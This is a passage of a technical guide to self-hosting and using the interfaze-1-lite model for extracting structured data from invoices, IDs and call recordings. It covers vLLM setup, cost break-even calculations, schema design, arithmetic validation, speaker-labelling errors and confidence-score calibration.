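2. Run `nvidia-smi`, which should list the GPU and its memory. For Docker, install Nvidia's container toolkit and run the command again inside a container, as Easy8's *server setup* guide recommends, because a container can fail to see a GPU that the host machine sees.
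3. Install vLLM. GitLab's *Deploy GPT OSS 120B with vLLM* offers three routes: a full script for a fresh machine, vLLM alone if the drivers are already there, or Docker.
4. Download one fixed revision of the model, so that a later change to the repository can't alter the results unnoticed.
5. Start the server with a short context limit, and raise it once everything works.

With placeholders for the repository and revision, the last two steps look like this:

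```
hf download OWNER/REPOSITORY --revision COMMIT --local-dir ./lite
vllm serve ./lite --max-model-len 32768 --host 127.0.0.1
```

The limit of 32,768 tokens covers input and output together, which is plenty for an invoice. The address 127.0.0.1 makes the server reachable only from the same machine. Anyone who opens the server to an office network should add an access key and firewall rules.

During startup, vLLM logs the memory available for the attention cache, or KV cache ("Available KV cache memory"), the number of tokens that fit in it ("GPU KV cache size"), and how many requests of the maximum length can run at once ("Maximum concurrency"). GitLab reproduces these log lines. The logged figures replace the estimates above.

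Several things can go wrong at this point:

- vLLM rejects the architecture. A model that joins specialist networks to a transformer is unusual, and vLLM can load only designs that it has code for. The remedy may be a newer version of vLLM, a plugin from Interfaze or Interfaze's own server.
- The server asks for permission to run code from the repository, through the option `--trust-remote-code`. Agreeing runs Interfaze's Python files with the server's access to the machine, so somebody should read them first. This is another reason to fix the revision.
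- The weights load, but the cache is too small for the maximum length. Lowering `--max-model-len` usually solves this. Storing the cache in 8 bits halves its size, possibly at some cost in accuracy.
- Text requests work but images or recordings fail. The server may support only the transformer, or a program for reading PDFs or audio may be missing.
- The server answers but leaves out bounding boxes, confidence scores or precontext. The code that assembles them may belong to the hosted service.

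The hardest fault to notice is when a server runs normally but the model is slightly wrong. FriendliAI documents a case in which SGLang, another serving program, treated a 16-bit part of the model as FP8 because of a naming mismatch in the configuration. The weights themselves were correct. Schema checks won't reliably catch this kind of fault. A user can check for it by sending twenty non-confidential pages to both the local copy and Interfaze's hosted version of the same model, then comparing the values they return. A few differences are normal, but many suggest a fault in the setup.

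### Self-hosting or the API

Interfaze charges $0.85 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for the hosted lite model. A page with 2,000 input and 500 output tokens therefore costs

2,000 × $0.00000085 + 500 × $0.0000015 = $0.00245

or about a quarter of a cent. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. That figure is an assumption, and a current quotation should replace it. Over a 720-hour month the rent comes to $1,800, which would pay for about 735,000 pages through the API. At $2 an hour the break-even point falls to about 588,000 pages, and at $4 it rises to nearly 1.2 million.

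The number of tokens per page matters even more, and 2,500 may be far too low. *Interfaze is up to 10x cheaper with better token efficiency and caching* gives figures for a one-page invoice sent to Interfaze's larger hosted model. OCR alone used 1,816 tokens and cost $0.00381, while the full model used 15,262 tokens and cost $0.02736. At that model's prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $3.50 per million output tokens, the full request must have used about 13,000 input tokens and 2,200 output tokens.

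An invoice doesn't contain 13,000 tokens of text. Interfaze explains that a chain of preprocessing steps adds to the input, and its post on costs says that the full model has to read "the tool result", an odd phrase for a design that supposedly avoids tool calls. If the hosted lite model counts tokens in the same way, the break-even point moves a long way:

| One invoice page | Input + output tokens | Lite API cost | Break-even pages per month | Break-even pages per rented hour |
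|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed page | 2,000 + 500 | $0.0025 | 735,000 | 1,020 |
| OCR alone | 1,270 + 540 | $0.0019 | 950,000 | 1,320 |
| Full model | 13,000 + 2,200 | $0.0144 | 125,000 | 170 |

The lower two rows are based on a single invoice, as Interfaze cautions. They also combine the larger model's token counts with the lite model's prices, so they could be too high or too low. Interfaze estimates that extracting fields from an ID or invoice with the larger model costs about $0.016. At the lite model's prices, the same work would cost between $0.007 and $0.009, which puts the break-even point at roughly 200,000 to 260,000 documents. Interfaze advises customers on its pricing page to send a test request and read the token count, which is much better than relying on any of these figures.

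The token count can also change later. Before the update that Interfaze describes, the same full request used 26,014 tokens, and OCR alone used 12,568. Prices per token stayed the same, so a customer's bill can fall, or in principle rise, without a change to the price list.

To break even in the first row of the table, one GPU would have to process 735,000 pages a month, or one page every 3.5 seconds, day and night. The nearest published speed is for the larger hosted model, which Vercel's *Interfaze models* page lists at 145 tokens a second with a delay of 0.9 seconds. At that speed, a page with 500 output tokens takes about 4.3 seconds, so a server that handled one page at a time would finish about 600,000 pages a month and never break even. vLLM can process many requests together, so an H100 may well manage several times that rate, but only a trial with real pages can confirm this. The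 trial should use the full pipeline, because a slow specialist or PDF converter could hold up the GPU.

Most offices don't produce invoices around the clock, so the last column of the table is more useful than the monthly figure. A firm can collect its pages, rent a GPU for a few hours to process them, and then shut it down. This costs less than the API if the server processes more than about 1,020 of the assumed pages per paid hour, including the time it takes to load the model. At two pages a second, 50,000 pages would take seven hours and cost about $17.50 in rent, compared with $122.50 through the API.

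Somebody has to install updates, watch for failures and restart the server, and the $105 saving would pay for only about one hour of an engineer's time. If the work takes ten hours a month at $100 an hour, the monthly total for a permanently rented GPU rises to $2,800, and the break-even point for the assumed page rises to about 1.14 million pages. A second GPU as a backup would add $1,800. For most small offices, cost is a poor reason to self-host unless the token counts from a test request are close to those in the full-model row.

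The API is also better suited to large, urgent jobs than a single GPU. In July, Interfaze allowed 50 requests a second on its hosted service. At one page per request, a customer could submit 735,000 pages in just over four hours, while a single GPU processing two pages a second would need more than four days.

The API also suits repeated work on the same files. Interfaze stores the results of the compute-heavy part of its first pass over a file, and says that further requests on that file then cost about a tenth as much. A team that often reruns its documents with a new schema would benefit, as long as it supplies each file at a stable URL instead of uploading it every time. vLLM can also reuse its cache when two prompts begin identically, which saves time on a rented GPU but doesn't reduce the rental price.

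Caching matters for confidential files because it is on by default and has to keep something derived from the document, even though Interfaze said in July that it doesn't store or log messages or prompts by default. Customers with strict confidentiality duties should ask what the cache contains, how long it lasts and how to turn it off. A firm whose rules forbid outside processing can skip the break-even calculation and compare the cost of its own GPU with the cost of typing in the invoices by hand.

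## Turning documents and recordings into structured data

Users of interfaze-1-lite decide which files to send, what schema to use and which values to check with ordinary code. Knowing the model's internal steps makes these choices easier, because different steps cause different kinds of errors. Interfaze has documented the steps only for Interfaze-Beta, and the table shows which parts the company has confirmed for interfaze-1-lite.

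| | Interfaze-1-lite | Interfaze-Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Reads images, PDFs and recordings | Yes | Yes |
| Fills a schema and returns JSON | Yes | Yes |
| Page steps: rendering, text detection, character recognition, line grouping, box correction | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| Speech steps: speech detection, transcription by segment, voice clustering, speaker matching | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| Speaker labels | Unconfirmed | Yes |
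| Raw results beside the answer; running one specialist alone | Unconfirmed | Yes |

The mistakes described below are still good test cases for interfaze-1-lite, since any system that reads pages and recordings can make them.

### From a page to lines of text

**Page rendering.** The system first turns every page into an image. It draws PDF pages at a fixed magnification that keeps small print legible, and it enlarges very small images. Enlarging a blurred digit doesn't make it sharper, so the user's most useful choice is the scanner's resolution. For ordinary print, 300 dots per inch is common.

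Many PDFs don't need OCR. If Northwind's accounting software produced the invoice, the file probably contains the exact characters, and a free program such as `pdftotext` can copy them with no risk of misreading a digit. Interfaze-Beta still converts the page to an image and reads that. The embedded text is worth keeping to compare with the model's answer.

The system reads each page independently. If a table continues on a second page that has no column headings, the OCR steps detect only loose words and numbers there, and the decoder has to join the two halves of the table. All the pages of one invoice should therefore go into one request, and a scan of several invoices should first be split into separate invoices.

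**Text detection.** Next, a network marks each region that contains text with a four-cornered shape, which can be tilted, and gives it a score. If the network misses the row for LiPo batteries on the Northwind invoice, and an optional second reader doesn't find it later, the answer will be valid JSON with three line items instead of four. Confidence scores won't reveal the problem, because the missed row has no score. The user can reduce the risk by straightening the page, cropping out the desk around it and avoiding shadows.

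**Character recognition.** Another network cuts out each region and converts the strip of image into a sequence of characters. It can misread a 6 as an 8, or merge a label with its value. Interfaze's *OCR (Optical Character Recognition)* shows both kinds of error in real output for a California driving licence. The label before the surname comes out as "EN", with a confidence of 0.31. It is almost certainly "LN", for last name, since the label on the next line is "FN". Further down, the label "RSTR" and its value "NONE" have merged into "RSTRNONE", with a confidence of 0.96.

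**Line grouping and reading order.** The detected regions have positions but no reading order. To find one, the software links neighbouring lines and scores each link by the lines' vertical overlap, horizontal distance and similarity in letter height. It then follows the best link from each line to the next without ever going back (a greedy method), so one bad link can disrupt the order of everything after it.

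Tables are particularly vulnerable to errors. On the Northwind invoice, the row for aluminium frame kits has the quantity 2 next to the amount 168.00. If the gap between the columns disappears, the amount becomes 2168.00. In the first row, the same error turns the 50.00 charged for four servo motors into 450.00, which looks much more believable.

The licence has a subtler ordering problem. The label for the issue date, "ISS", ends one line, and the next line starts with a document number that contains the date 08/13/2021. The likely issue date, 07/25/2022, comes after that number. A program that took the first date after "ISS" would store the wrong one. Developers who write their own rules for OCR text should use the coordinates as well as the word order.

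**Box correction.** The optional second reader works at a higher resolution or by a different method. The software matches its results to the first reader's by comparing the text and the positions of the boxes. The measure for positions is

overlap = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by at least one box

The overlap score ranges from 0 for boxes that don't touch to 1 for identical boxes. The second reader can supply boxes that the first one missed. If the system has only a box for the whole line, it estimates each word's position from the number of characters. A line 300 pixels wide with 20 characters gets 15 pixels per character, even though a W is wider than an i. The resulting box is accurate enough to highlight a word for a reviewer but not to crop a single digit. If the positions still conflict, a small language model suggests local changes, which must keep the reading order.

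Some text can still lack a box. In the licence output, the box for the line "SEX M HAIR BLK EYES BLK" is 55 pixels wide and covers only "SEX M". The hair and eye colours appear in the text but have no word boxes, so software that highlights each value for a reviewer could not highlight them.

**Filling the schema.** In the last step, a vision-language model can receive the page image, a short version of the OCR text and the schema as a JSON template. The model runs only if the overall OCR confidence is low or the user asks for structured extraction. The decoder then writes the final answer. The user has the most control over this step because the schema and the prompt determine what the model looks for.

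### Designing the schema

Interfaze's examples use different data types for amounts. The invoice schema in Interfaze's *Document intelligence like you trained your own OCR model* defines them as text and has no descriptions, while the JSON on the company's November home page gives the total as a number.

Software can add values immediately if they are extracted as numbers, but the conversion discards information. An invoice number such as 00731 becomes 731, and "1.250" might mean 1.25 or, on a German invoice, 1250. Identifiers should always be text. For money, a cautious approach is to ask for the printed digits as text and convert them in code, where a failed conversion produces an error that someone will notice.

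A schema for the Northwind invoice could look like this in Python, using the Pydantic library that Interfaze's examples also use:

```python
from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field

class Item(BaseModel):
    description: str | None
    quantity: int | None
    amount: str | None = Field(
        description="Amount for the whole row. Digits and decimal point only.")

class Invoice(BaseModel):
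    invoice_number: str | None = Field(
        description="The number after 'No.', copied exactly.")
    issue_date: str | None = Field(
        description="Date of issue, not of payment, as YYYY-MM-DD.")
    currency: Literal["USD", "CAD", "other"] | None
    items: list[Item]
    subtotal: str | None = Field(
        description="Copy from the page, digits only. Do not calculate.")
    tax: str | None = Field(
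        description="Copy from the page, digits only. Do not calculate.")
    total: str | None = Field(
        description="Copy from the page, digits only. Do not calculate.")
    paid_note: str | None = Field(
        description="Any note or stamp saying the invoice is paid.")
```

The descriptions matter because the same page can support several answers. Northwind's invoice has two dates in different formats, 2026-06-28 at the top and "PAID 06/30/2026" at the bottom, and a field called `date` with no description could receive either. Leaving out a field can also cause errors. Interfaze's sample JSON has no field for the paid note, so an accounting program relying on it could pay the bill a second time.

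The licence schema has descriptions, but "First name on the ID" is still ambiguous. The OCR line reads "FN IVÁN ICHET", and the final answer contains only "IVÁN". "ICHET" may be a second given name or a misreading of one. If the user's records include middle names, the answer is incomplete, although it arguably follows the instruction. "All given names on the FN line" would be a better description.

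Dates need the same care. The licence gives the date of birth as 09/12/1987, which means 12 September in California but 9 December in much of Europe. Both are valid dates, so a format check can't detect a swapped day and month. The schema can have separate fields for the printed text and the converted date, so that a reviewer can check the conversion.

#### Fields with no answer

All four fields in Interfaze's licence schema require text. If a card has no visible licence number, the model cannot leave that field empty without violating the schema.

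The reason is how software enforces a schema. In one common method, available in vLLM, the server blocks every token that would break the schema as the model generates its answer, and the model chooses from the rest. If the schema requires text, the server blocks `null`, JSON's marker for an empty value, so the model has to write something else. It might write "N/A" or an empty string, which are fairly easy to catch, or it might make up a plausible licence number.

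In the Northwind schema, `str | None` allows either text or `null`, but the field is still required because it has no default value. Requiring the field is better than letting the model omit it, since a missing field could mean either that the page has no such value or that the model skipped the field. The prompt should also tell the model to use `null` when the page doesn't give a value, because allowing `null` in the schema won't by itself stop the model from guessing.

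A `null` can mean that a value is missing from the page or that it is unreadable, for example because of a coffee stain. For important fields, a second field can record the status as "found", "not on page" or "unreadable". Northwind can ignore a missing purchase order number, but somebody should check an unreadable one. Tax needs a similar distinction between a printed 0.00 and no tax line.

Fixed lists of choices also need an option for values that aren't listed. The currency field above includes "other" because a dollar sign alone doesn't establish that an invoice is in US dollars. If the only choices were "USD" and "EUR", the model would have to assign one of them to an invoice in Australian dollars.

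#### Values that need a calculation

Interfaze's July home page showed an identity card with an extracted age of 61 and a note saying the model had derived it from the birth date 05/01/1965 as of 28 June 2026. The note is useful because the age will eventually be out of date, and because it shows which date the model took as today's. A local copy of the model may not have the current date unless the prompt includes it.

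A program can calculate an age or a due date exactly, so the safest approach is to have the model extract the printed date and then do the calculation in code. The model is more useful for decisions that are hard to program, such as whether a line item is a part or a service.

### Checking the invoice

Interfaze pointed out in May that most language models are good at following a JSON schema but bad at filling it with accurate values. Values extracted from an invoice are easier to check because its figures have to agree with each other.

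The four amounts on Northwind's invoice are for whole rows, so the program shouldn't multiply them by the quantities:

50.00 + 168.00 + 89.70 + 145.00 = 452.70

That matches the printed subtotal. Tax at 8.5% is 38.4795, which rounds to the printed 38.48, and

452.70 + 38.48 = 491.18

which is the printed total. Two comparisons in Python cover the addition:

```python
from decimal import Decimal

rows = sum(Decimal(item.amount) for item in invoice.items)
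rows_ok = rows == Decimal(invoice.subtotal)
total_ok = (Decimal(invoice.subtotal) + Decimal(invoice.tax)
            == Decimal(invoice.total))
```

`Decimal` avoids the small rounding errors of ordinary computer numbers. If a value is `null` or contains a stray letter, the code stops with an error, and the program should send that invoice to a person. Other invoices may need extra terms for discounts, shipping or deposits. A tax rate check should allow a difference of a cent or two, because some suppliers round the tax on each row.

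Now suppose the model reads 168.00 as 188.00. The rows then add up to 472.70, which is 20.00 more than the subtotal, so the check fails. Because the difference is exactly 20.00, a reviewer can look for a wrong digit in the tens column before rereading the whole invoice.

| Error | Value in the output | Sum of rows | Does the sum check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | Frame kits cost 188.00 | 472.70 | Yes, 20.00 too high |
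| Merged column | Frame kits cost 2168.00 | 2,452.70 | Yes, 2,000.00 too high |
| Missed line | No battery row | 363.00 | Yes, 89.70 too low |
| Swapped amounts | Motors cost 168.00 and frame kits 50.00 | 452.70 | No |
| Wrong quantity | 8 batteries instead of 3 | 452.70 | No |
| Wrong invoice number | INV-20981 instead of INV-20931 | 452.70 | No |

The wrong invoice number is probably the most troublesome of the last three, because it will pass a pattern check too. If Northwind sends the invoice again and the model reads the number correctly the second time, software that looks for duplicates will treat them as two different invoices. Comparing the number with a list of open invoices, or with the PDF's embedded text if it has any, can reveal the error.

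The sum check can also pass when the figures are wrong, which is why the schema includes the instruction "Do not calculate". If a model misreads 168.00 as 188.00 and then calculates the other figures itself, it will return a subtotal of 472.70, tax of 40.18 and a total of 512.88, which add up but are all wrong. The instruction reduces this risk but can't remove it, so a program should also search the page's text for the returned total. Here the search would catch the error, because "512.88" doesn't appear on Northwind's invoice.

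The hosted service provides text for this search in precontext, the specialists' raw results. Three details can trip up a developer there:

- Interfaze's sample code reads the first item in the precontext list. According to Interfaze's *Precontext*, a request can produce several items, including several from the same task. Code should select them by name and check every match.
- Streamed responses leave precontext out unless the request includes a special header.
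- The OCR documentation has LangChain code that prints precontext, but the precontext page warns that it isn't available through LangChain, a popular programming framework.

If a local copy of interfaze-1-lite returns no precontext, a separate OCR program can supply the text. It may be a better check than precontext, since it is less likely to make the same mistake as the model.

Other documents repeat information too. The sample licence prints the date of birth twice, once as 09/12/1987 and once as 09121987, so a program can compare them. Contracts often give a sum in both words and figures. The schema should have a separate field for each version, because with a single field the model may return one value without reporting that the two differ.

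### From a recording to a labelled transcript

**Speech detection.** For a recording, a small network first estimates how likely each short moment is to contain speech. The software keeps the moments above a threshold and joins them into segments. Quiet or distant speech may fall below the threshold, leaving a gap in the transcript that looks just like silence. To check for missed speech, a user can listen to a few of the long gaps between timestamps.

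**Time-frequency picture.** The system samples sound 16,000 times a second and converts it into something like a low-resolution image. Time runs along one side, pitch runs along the other, and brightness stands for loudness. The calculation is

*z* = log(*M*|*X*|² + ε)

where *X* gives the strength of each frequency in a short slice of sound, *M* adds neighbouring frequencies together into bands that suit human hearing, and ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The user's choice at this point is the recording itself. Traditional phone lines cut off most sound above about 3,400 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies, and converting the file to a higher sampling rate later can't restore it. Interfaze's *Speech to Text (STT)* advertises automatic noise removal for the hosted model, which may help with background hum but can't recover missing frequencies.

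**Transcription by segment.** A language detector supplies the expected language, and a transcription network uses it to turn each segment's picture into text. The network processes each segment separately, so spelling can change from one to the next. The sample interview in Interfaze's *STT Speaker Diarization* contains both "Lending Club" and "LendingClub", and both "ten minute" and "10-minute". A program that groups calls by company name should match names against a customer list instead of relying on identical spelling.

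One apparent error in the same interview is harder to notice because the sentence is grammatical and would fit any text field. The guest says that an interviewer named Paul opened a computer and checked a share price, and the transcript gives the host's reply as "I checked you on the spot." The host almost certainly meant that Paul had checked. If a schema had a field for who did the checking, it could easily be filled with the wrong person.

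**Voice vectors and clustering.** A separate branch determines who is speaking. It converts the recording to a single channel, divides it into segments, and turns the voice in each segment into a vector. Similar voices should produce vectors that point in similar directions. The clustering program can start by treating every segment as a different speaker, then repeatedly merge the two most similar groups until a learned stopping rule is met. Stopping too early can split one person into two speakers, while stopping too late can merge two people with similar voices. Interfaze's sample schema includes the number of speakers, which provides a simple check when the number of participants in a call is known.

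The resulting labels, such as `SPEAKER_00` and `SPEAKER_01`, are anonymous and don't follow the order in which people speak. In the sample interview, `SPEAKER_01` talks first. Each label applies only within one file, so `SPEAKER_00` may be Northwind's clerk in one call and Acme's bookkeeper in the next. A developer can add a field for each speaker's role and ask the model to fill it in from the conversation, with "unknown" as an option.

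To match speakers to text, the software gives each piece of transcript the label of the speaker segment that overlaps it for the longest time.

The timestamps may be rough. In the sample interview, many neighbouring pieces have the same length. For example, two pieces of 3.08 seconds are followed by two of 2.60 seconds, and the breaks fall in the middle of sentences. The software seems to have cut longer stretches into equal parts without measuring when each word occurred. A 10.18-second passage in Interfaze's podcast example from May is also divided almost exactly into thirds. The company mentioned "STT word level accuracy" in the title of a June update, so the timing may have improved since.

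### When two people talk at once

In a short, invented part of the call between Acme and Northwind, Acme's bookkeeper asks why the bill includes tax. Northwind's clerk speaks from 2.0 to 7.0 seconds, saying "We can take the tax off if you have an exemption certificate." The bookkeeper interrupts from 5.8 to 7.6 seconds with "I'll send it by Friday."

During the overlap, the transcription network picks up the bookkeeper's louder voice and omits the words "exemption certificate". The speaker branch still detects the clerk's voice and assigns the time up to 7.0 seconds to `SPEAKER_00` and only the last 0.6 seconds to the bookkeeper, `SPEAKER_01`.

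| Piece of transcript | Time in seconds | Overlap with `SPEAKER_00` | Overlap with `SPEAKER_01` | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why is there tax on this?" | 0.0–2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | `SPEAKER_01`, correct |
| "We can take the tax off if you have an" | 2.0–5.8 | 3.8 | 0 | `SPEAKER_00`, correct |
| "I'll send it by Friday." | 5.8–7.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | `SPEAKER_00`, wrong |

In the transcript, Northwind now promises to send something by Friday. If the schema has a field for the next action and who is responsible for it, the answer will name the wrong company. Acme will wait for a document it was supposed to send, so the tax will stay on the bill.

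This example assumes that the speaker branch assigns each moment to one person. If two speakers' segments could cover the same time, the bookkeeper's would run from 5.8 to 7.6 seconds, and its overlap of 1.8 seconds would exceed the clerk's 1.2. The paper gives each segment a single speaker label but doesn't specify whether two segments can cover the same time.

For phone calls, the best solution is often to keep each party on a separate channel, which many phone systems can record. Interfaze-Beta's speaker branch mixes the channels, so a user can split them first, transcribe each one separately and combine the results by timestamp. Every word from the bookkeeper's channel then belongs to the bookkeeper, even during an interruption.

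Speakers are harder to separate when a meeting is recorded with one microphone. pyannoteAI's dedicated diarization service can return the probability of overlapping speech at each moment and a confidence score for each segment. According to the paper, Interfaze's raw speech results include speaker labels, but the published example contains only text and timestamps. For confidential meetings, the open-source pyannote.audio software can run locally. If a decision depends on who said something, a person should listen to that part of the recording.

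### One specialist or the full model

On the hosted service, running one specialist alone is better when the user needs everything on the page or in the recording in a fixed format, for example to make an archive searchable, add subtitles or highlight words on a scan. Interfaze advertises OCR on a single page in less than five seconds. Filling a custom schema requires the full model, which is also safer for poor scans, where OCR alone has left out whole lines.

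A user can also combine the two. Suppose a 200-page bundle contains 12 pages of invoices. At the prices Interfaze gives for one invoice page on its larger hosted model, running OCR alone on all 200 pages costs about $0.76. A program can then search the text for words such as "invoice" and "amount due" and send the 12 matching pages to the full model for another $0.33. Sending all 200 pages to the full model would cost about $5.47. The cheaper method will miss an invoice if OCR fails to read the search words, so it is worth testing first on a bundle with a known number of invoices.

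Long recordings are another reason to run a specialist alone. Interfaze's sample diarization schema includes the full text and then repeats it in pieces, each with its speaker and times. At 150 words a minute, the words take about 400 tokens a minute because the model writes them twice. The interview has roughly 20 pieces a minute, so if the labels and times take 30 tokens per piece, they add another 600. A response limited to 32,000 tokens would run out after about half an hour of audio. Removing the full-text field saves around 200 tokens a minute and loses nothing, since a program can join the pieces.

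Interfaze's 95-minute podcast example avoids that limit by running only the speech specialist, but its output has no speaker labels. Cutting the recording into shorter files keeps the labels, but the same speaker may be `SPEAKER_00` in one file and `SPEAKER_01` in the next, so somebody has to match them up.

The full model may also lose details from long recordings. The paper explains that small summarization networks shorten very long transcripts before they reach the decoder, but it doesn't define "very long". A summary could easily drop an invoice number that somebody mentioned once. For this kind of detail, it is safer to transcribe the recording first, divide the transcript into overlapping sections and run the extraction on each section separately. The overlap keeps a sentence at a boundary whole in at least one section, and a program can remove duplicate values.

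## Using confidence scores to decide what a person checks

Arithmetic checks can confirm an invoice's amounts but not its number, dates or names. To save time on those fields, a person can check just the values with low confidence scores. On its November home page, Interfaze advises customers to do this "instead of trusting them blindly". The method works only if errors tend to get low scores, which depends on what the scores measure.

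### Where a score can come from

Older OCR programs use separate networks to find text and to read it, as Interfaze's *CNN + VLM > VLM* explains, and each can produce a score. The text detector's score is the chance that a region contains text, so it can be close to 1 even for a smudged line that nobody could read. The character recognizer's score is more useful for catching misreadings, because it falls when two characters fit the image almost equally well.

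The decoder has a probability for each token it writes. Multiplying them gives a score for a whole value:

P(value) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If the decoder writes 491.18 as three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 1.00 and 0.97, the score is their product, 0.96. vLLM can return these probabilities on request. The probabilities can be high even when a coffee stain hides the total on the page.

A schema can also inflate confidence scores. Suppose an invoice is in Australian dollars and the decoder gives AUD a probability of 0.90, USD 0.08 and EUR 0.02. If the schema allows only USD and EUR, the software blocks AUD. If the score is calculated after blocking, the probability of USD rises from 0.08 to 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 0.80.

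Extend, a competing extraction service, is phasing out its confidence score based on token probabilities, according to its documentation page *Confidence scores*. Extend recommends using its OCR score with a separate review system instead.

Finally, a model can write a confidence score as part of its answer, the way it writes any other number. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, asked OpenAI models to do this on a very hard set of questions. o1's average confidence was 93%, but only 8% of its answers were right. The newer o3 averaged 55% confidence and 20% accuracy. These figures are for exam questions and don't apply to invoices, but they are a good reason to test a written score before using it.

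### Which scores Interfaze returns

Interfaze documents confidence scores for its hosted model, which it calls Interfaze-Beta. One of the company's pages shows raw OCR output with scores and lists a price for interfaze-1-lite, but Interfaze doesn't specify which model produced the output. No row of the table is confirmed for interfaze-1-lite, so the table shows what to look for when testing that model.

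| Output | Score in the hosted model's documentation | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| OCR text | One for most words, and an average for each line | Character recognizer |
| Object in a picture | One for each object | Object detector |
| Field in the user's schema | None, unless the developer matches the value to OCR words | Character recognizer, through the match |
| Transcript | None, only text and times | – |
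| Calculated value | One in a home page example | Unexplained |

The missing speech scores matter because transcripts contain errors that a score might have exposed. In a noisy sample recording from Interfaze, a speaker demonstrates a device that isolates one person's voice. The transcript has "target speed steering system", almost certainly a mistake for "target speech hearing system". The November home page shows a score of 0.97 beside a recorded question about a train station, so the company may have added speech scores, or the score may only be part of the illustration. The speech network described in the paper calculates a probability for each piece of a word, so a developer with the weights might be able to extract a score.

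The paper is unclear about what the OCR confidence score measures. In one formula, each line of text gets the detector's score. Each word's score comes from a part of the network that puts boxes around single characters or, when only the line has a box, from interpolation along the line. The sample driving licence suggests that word scores reflect how well the network read the text. The misread label "EN" scores 0.31, while the two words of the surname next to it, which is just as easy to detect, score 0.95 and 0.92.

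The scores in another of Interfaze's samples, a list of English words with Telugu translations, are harder to explain. The four scores on the first line are 1.00, 0.96, 0.88 and 0.96, and the second line has exactly the same scores for different words. That could be a coincidence on a clean image, but it would be a surprising one if a network had scored each word from its own pixels.

#### Matching scores to fields

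In Interfaze's *Structured Outputs*, the returned object contains only the fields in the developer's schema, and any scores are in precontext, the specialists' raw results. The developer has to connect the two. This function finds a value among the OCR words and returns its lowest word score:

```python
def value_score(value, words):
    """words holds (text, score) pairs in reading order."""
    parts = (value or "").split()
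    n = len(parts)
    if n == 0:
        return None
    runs = [words[i:i + n] for i in range(len(words) - n + 1)]
    scores = [min(score for _, score in run) for run in runs
              if [text for text, _ in run] == parts]
    return min(scores, default=None)
```

The confidence scores for the licence are 0.70 for the first name, 0.92 for the surname, 0.99 for the date of birth and 0.95 for the licence number. A threshold of 0.90 would send only the first name to a person, who would probably find "IVÁN" correct. Real code also has to remove currency signs, because "491.18" won't match "$491.18".

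The lowest word score is a better guide to what a person should check than the line average, because averaging hides a low score. The line with "EN" averages 0.73, which is the plain mean of its three word scores, although the paper describes an average weighted by length, which would have given 0.84.

Line averages also leave out words that have no score. Nine of the licence's 45 words have none, including the holder's weight and what is probably the issue date, yet the line containing that date averages 0.95. Code should treat a missing score as a failed check.

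A value can also lack a score because the decoder changed it. In the handwritten poem, the OCR network read "linen" with a score of 0.55, but the decoder wrote "Luna" in the final answer, which is probably right. The 0.55 applies to "linen", so the function returns no score for "Luna" and a person would check it.

Adding a `confidence` field to the schema looks easier, but the decoder then generates the score itself. It may copy the score from a specialist model. Its output can match a specialist's, as in Interfaze's photograph of a construction site, where the left, top and right edges of the decoder's box for a crane match the object detector's. But the schema doesn't force the decoder to copy, so a developer should compare its scores with those in the precontext on a few dozen pages before relying on them.

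### Confidence in a calculated value

Interfaze's July home page shows an age of 61 extracted from an identity card, with a confidence score of 0.98 and a bounding box. The number 61 isn't printed on the card, so the box must mark the evidence for it, almost certainly the birth date 05/01/1965. A reviewer who looks inside the box will see a date and have to calculate the age from it.

The score is harder to interpret. The age is right if the model read the birth date correctly, used the correct current date and subtracted correctly. If the probabilities of these steps were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, their product would be 0.98. Interfaze doesn't explain whether it calculated the score this way, copied it from the OCR of the date or had the decoder write it.

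Those three possibilities have different consequences because the age can be right when the date is wrong. The example gives the age as of 28 June 2026. The age is 61 whether 05/01 means 5 January or 1 May, and it is still 61 if the model misreads the day as 07. If the model misreads the year as 1966, the age is wrong. A score of 0.98 for the age therefore doesn't show that the date is right, and a score for the date is only a rough guide to whether the age is right.

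Calculating in code avoids this problem, because each printed value keeps its own score. Northwind's due date depends on the issue date and the payment terms, and the terms score 0.88 in the company's example. If the issue date scored 0.99, the due date's score should be no more than about 0.87, and a person would check the terms.

### Measuring calibration

A set of scores is well calibrated if values with a score of 0.70 are right about 70% of the time, values with 0.95 about 95% of the time, and so on. To measure this, a user needs a sample of values with known correct answers. The user groups the values by score and compares each group's average score with the share that are right. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 values:

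| Score | Values | Average score | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 to 1.00 | 700 | 0.99 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 200 | 0.94 | 3 | 98.5% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 60 | 0.86 | 10 | 83.3% |
| Below 0.80 | 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 35.0% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − average scoreᵦ|

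where *n*ᵦ is the number of values in group *b* and *N* is the total. Here it is about 2.7 percentage points. That sounds fine, but in the lowest group the gap is 25 points, and it barely affects the total because the group has only 40 values. The table is more useful than the summary.

Han and colleagues used ten groups of equal width, which suits scores that are spread out, but OCR scores cluster near the top. On the sample licence, 31 of the 36 scored words have scores of 0.90 or more and would fall into the same group. Using narrower groups at the top separates these scores.

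A low calibration error can also be misleading. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence scores with random numbers and measured the error again. The error for o3 was 34%, far lower than o1's 83%, but it was only 36% with random scores, so o3's own scores were hardly better than chance. A user should also check that accuracy rises from group to group, as it does in the table.

Interfaze describes the specialists' confidence as "calibrated", but neither the paper nor the documentation pages that describe the scores report a calibration test. Until somebody publishes one, users can treat 0.95 as a high score but not as a 95% chance that the output is correct.

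Research on other document models supports that caution. Some vision-language models are almost perfectly calibrated when they extract data from documents, and others are severely overconfident. Model size is a poor predictor of calibration. Confidence scores tend to be more accurate when the model gets OCR text along with the page image, which favours designs like Interfaze's. But calibration has to be measured separately for each model, so results for the hosted Interfaze-1 wouldn't carry over to interfaze-1-lite.

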